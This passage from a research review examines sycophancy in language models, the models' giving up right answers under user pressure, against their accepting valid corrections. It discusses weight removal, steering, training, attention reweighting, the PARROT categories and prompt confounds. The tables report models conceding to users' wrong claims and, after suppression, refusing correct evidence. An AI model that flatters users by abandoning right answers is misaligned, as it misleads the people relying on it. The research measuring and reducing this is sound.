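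Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had first answered wrongly, along with claims supporting the right answer. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the claim.

| | Claims from the user | Claims from a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Each of these figures averages over right and wrong claims, so none is a rate of wrongful concession. If the two kinds count equally, the averages still imply that Opus 5 rejected at least 46% of the right answers that a reliable source offered, even if it accepted no wrong ones. They also imply that Sonnet 5 accepted at least 56% of the users' wrong claims. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, partly because it changes its answers less readily for anyone.

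The same thing happened within individual models. Shapira and colleagues tried system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user, and they also tried steering in two open models. The prompts mentioned only the user, but the models also became less likely to follow the reliable source. The drop in agreement with the user and the drop in following the source had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

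A high correlation means that the two drops grow together, but either could be larger. The drop in following the reliable source also includes both lost corrections and avoided errors. The figures therefore suggest a trade-off but aren't enough to complete the selectivity test.

### Removing weights

A second experiment by Shapira and colleagues treats right and wrong claims separately. They looked for the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely a sycophantic reply would become if they set that weight to zero:

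score = average of −*w* ∂ℓ/∂*w*

Here ℓ is the loss, which is higher when the model finds the reply less likely. They averaged each weight's score over 512 sycophantic replies, excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, or about one weight in ten million. When a user pushed back, Llama then gave up 48.6% of its right answers, down from 84.7%, and Qwen gave up 14.8%, down from 38.1%. Removing similar weights at random had almost no effect.

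The published tables also give the shift in log odds towards a user's claim before and after the change. The next table shows how much each shift shrank.

| User's message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| States the right answer when the model is wrong | 50% | 30% |
| States a wrong answer when the model is right | 35% | 42% |
| Doubts a wrong answer | 17% | 35% |
| Doubts a right answer | 11% | 39% |

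Judged by these shifts, the method is modestly selective in Qwen but not in Llama, where helpful messages lost more of their influence than harmful ones. The two models differ in the same way on claims from reliable sources. This is only an approximate version of the test, because log odds can shift without changing the answer.

Shapira and colleagues also selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, not users. Depending on the model, 30% to 39% of these weights were also selected for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, while weights selected for factual recall overlapped by about 1%. Sycophancy and useful updating therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

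Their prompt results also show a harm that the selectivity test wouldn't detect. A system prompt telling the model to avoid being overly agreeable reduced Llama's sycophancy on the original wording from 57.4% to 21.8%, a bigger drop than removing weights produced. But it also lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 57.0% to 35.9% when no user had made any claim. A gate that acts only after a challenge can't lower accuracy in that setting.

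### Training for both skills

Training can produce the same trade-off. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* trained models to keep right answers when a user suggested a wrong one, then measured corrections with the reference notes described earlier.

On EX-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, this training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's wrongful concessions by 32.9 points, from about 91%, and its corrections by 53.7 points, from about 80%. The training removed roughly a third of the wrongful concessions but two-thirds of the corrections, so the model had mostly become more stubborn.

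On PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and things, the results were much better. Wrongful concessions fell by 41.9 points and corrections rose by 9.6, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable. Training the models on both skills at once helped, but each of the four models still failed to improve at both on at least one dataset.

This test also has a weakness, because right and wrong answers receive different kinds of message. A model could do well by learning to ignore "I think the answer is" and accept "Here is a reference note". Even before any training, all four models made fewer corrections when the same note was presented as the user's opinion. For Gemma-3-4B, the average correction rate fell from 59.8% to 44.7%.

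The paper also reports that the steering patterns for yielding to pressure and for accepting evidence point in similar directions. This alone is weak evidence of a shared cause. Lee found a similarity of 0.785 between two such patterns, where 1 would mean the same direction, but withdrew the measurement after randomly shuffling the labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9.

### Evidence that the two can separate

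The steering results for Qwen and the figures for Claude come from models that had to answer immediately. Lee's prompts called for the option letter right away, and Shapira and colleagues told the models to return only a letter. This probably makes the trade-off look worse than it is, since letting Qwen3-4B write full replies more than doubled its correction rate on ARC-Challenge without adding wrongful concessions.

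Lee concludes that the tension between resisting pressure and accepting correction is partly an artifact of cutting off the model's reasoning. This is plausible, but Lee didn't repeat the Qwen steering or gating experiments with full replies, so we don't know whether a gate would then be more selective.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, tried to separate the user's pressure from the evidence. Their method, SPAE, first asks the model to quote the parts of the prompt that apply pressure and the parts that provide information. It then changes how much attention the model pays to each part as it answers. If a group of tokens receives a share *s* of the attention, a multiplier *λ* changes that share to:

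*s*′ = *λs*/(1 + (*λ* − 1)*s*)

For example, a multiplier of 0.25 reduces a share of 40% to about 14%. SPAE uses a multiplier below 1 for pressure and above 1 for information.

In one test, the user asserted one wrong answer while a passage supported a different one. With SPAE, the model followed the user 5.5% of the time, down from 22.5%, and followed the passage 58.2% of the time, up from 44.0%. Pressure can therefore lose influence while evidence gains it, which a simple increase in stubbornness can't explain.

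However, He and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and they altered the passages to support false answers. They counted it as a success when the model followed the passage and replaced a true answer with a false one. The test shows that SPAE makes models more responsive to documents, but not that it preserves corrections. SPAE also treats a user's unsupported claim as pressure even when the user is right. In *Not One Belief*, users who stated the right answer without evidence were the main source of corrections, so SPAE might block many such corrections.

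### Counting stubborn errors

A single rate can't show what happens to right and wrong first answers separately. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli (2025) use eight categories instead. They gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, first in a neutral form and then with a supposed expert confidently claiming that a wrong option was correct. The table shows the counts for an old model and a newer one.

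| PARROT category | Neutral answer | Answer after the claim | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust correct | Right | Right | 238 | 1,191 |
| Sycophantic compliance | Right | The user's wrong answer | 698 | 7 |
| Eroded correctness | Right | Another wrong answer | 3 | 3 |
| Self-correction | Wrong | Right | 1 | 14 |
| Stubborn error | Wrong | The same wrong answer | 15 | 45 |
| Confused drift | Wrong | A new wrong answer, not the user's | 0 | 2 |
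| Convergent error | Wrong | The user's wrong answer | 222 | 5 |
| Reinforced error | The user's wrong answer | The user's wrong answer | 125 | 35 |

GPT-4 ended up with the user's answer on 80.3% of the questions, but a third of those cases began with a wrong answer. Its loss of right answers was 701 out of 939, or 75%. GPT-5 lost 10 out of 1,201. (These are not quite concessions, because the model answered the second prompt without seeing its first answer.)

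In the 45 "stubborn errors", GPT-5's own answer was wrong, but it was still right to reject the user's claim, because the user's claims in this test were always wrong. Çelebi and colleagues rightly warn against mistaking such errors for robustness. But the stubbornness that matters for a gate is refusing a valid correction, and their test can't show whether the model would have accepted one.

Running the questions a third time, with a user who endorses the right answer, would fix this. A wrong answer that didn't change would then count as a refused correction, and a change from wrong to right as an accepted one. Together with the existing counts, these new counts would provide both halves of the selectivity test.

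Some of the published counts also need checking. For GPT-4o-mini, the categories that require a changed answer add up to 24.6% of the questions, but the model's rate of change is listed as only 14.1% in another table in the paper. The counts for GPT-4 and GPT-5 match their reported rates of change.

### Confounds in the prompts

Small changes in wording can affect results as much as the choice of method. *SycEval* compared objections made before the model answers with objections made afterwards, found that the earlier ones caused more sycophancy, and attributed this to timing. But its two mildest early objections name an answer, while the matching later ones do not. When Gupta and colleagues made both versions name an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of five tests.

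They also report wrongful concessions and corrections separately. The next table shows their results for 42 questions that each model first answered correctly and 40 that it first answered wrongly, with 20 sampled replies per question. Any answer the user names is wrong for the first group and right for the second.

| User's message | Qwen2.5-3B, wrongful concessions | Qwen2.5-3B, corrections | Qwen3-4B, wrongful concessions | Qwen3-4B, corrections |
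|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes, names no answer | 18.5% | 12.1% | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Disputes and names an answer | 43.5% | 77.8% | 1.0% | 42.4% |
| The same, without the word "concise" | 30.7% | 76.8% | 1.7% | 38.1% |

Removing the word "concise" from the user's message prevented 29% of Qwen2.5-3B's wrongful concessions and only 1% of its corrections, so it did better than Lee's steering on the selectivity test. Removing the word didn't help Qwen3-4B, which made few wrongful concessions anyway. The number of questions is small, but the result shows how easily a researcher could credit a method with an effect that came from the prompt.

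The position of an instruction also matters. On free-text questions, Gupta and colleagues moved a request for a concise answer from the user's objection to the original question. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of wrongful concessions fell from 54.7% to 42.8%, while its correction rate barely changed. The combined rate fell by only 5.1 points, so it did not reflect most of the improvement. Moving the request had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B.

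Strict formatting instructions can also leave the model too little space to reason in its reply. On multiple-choice questions, Llama gave up 59.5% of its right answers when the objection contained no formatting instruction and 80.1% when the objection asked for a single letter. With the single-letter instruction, the typical reply was one character long.

Gupta and colleagues recommend checking whether the compared prompts name an answer and where each instruction appears, and reporting changes in both directions. Researchers can test a simple gate without any differences in prompt wording by applying it to one set of recorded replies, much as *The Calibration Floor* does for revisions.

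A gate would still need testing on several kinds of challenge, because a threshold that works for one may fail for another. Shapira and colleagues trained a probe to recognize sycophantic replies to users who suggested a wrong answer along with the question. On new questions with the same wording, the probe was 99.4% accurate. When users instead objected after the model had answered, its AUROC was still 0.79, but its accuracy at the original threshold fell to 50.8%, about the same as guessing. The probe classified replies rather than measuring confidence in the first answer, so a confidence gate may do better, especially if it measures confidence before the user objects.
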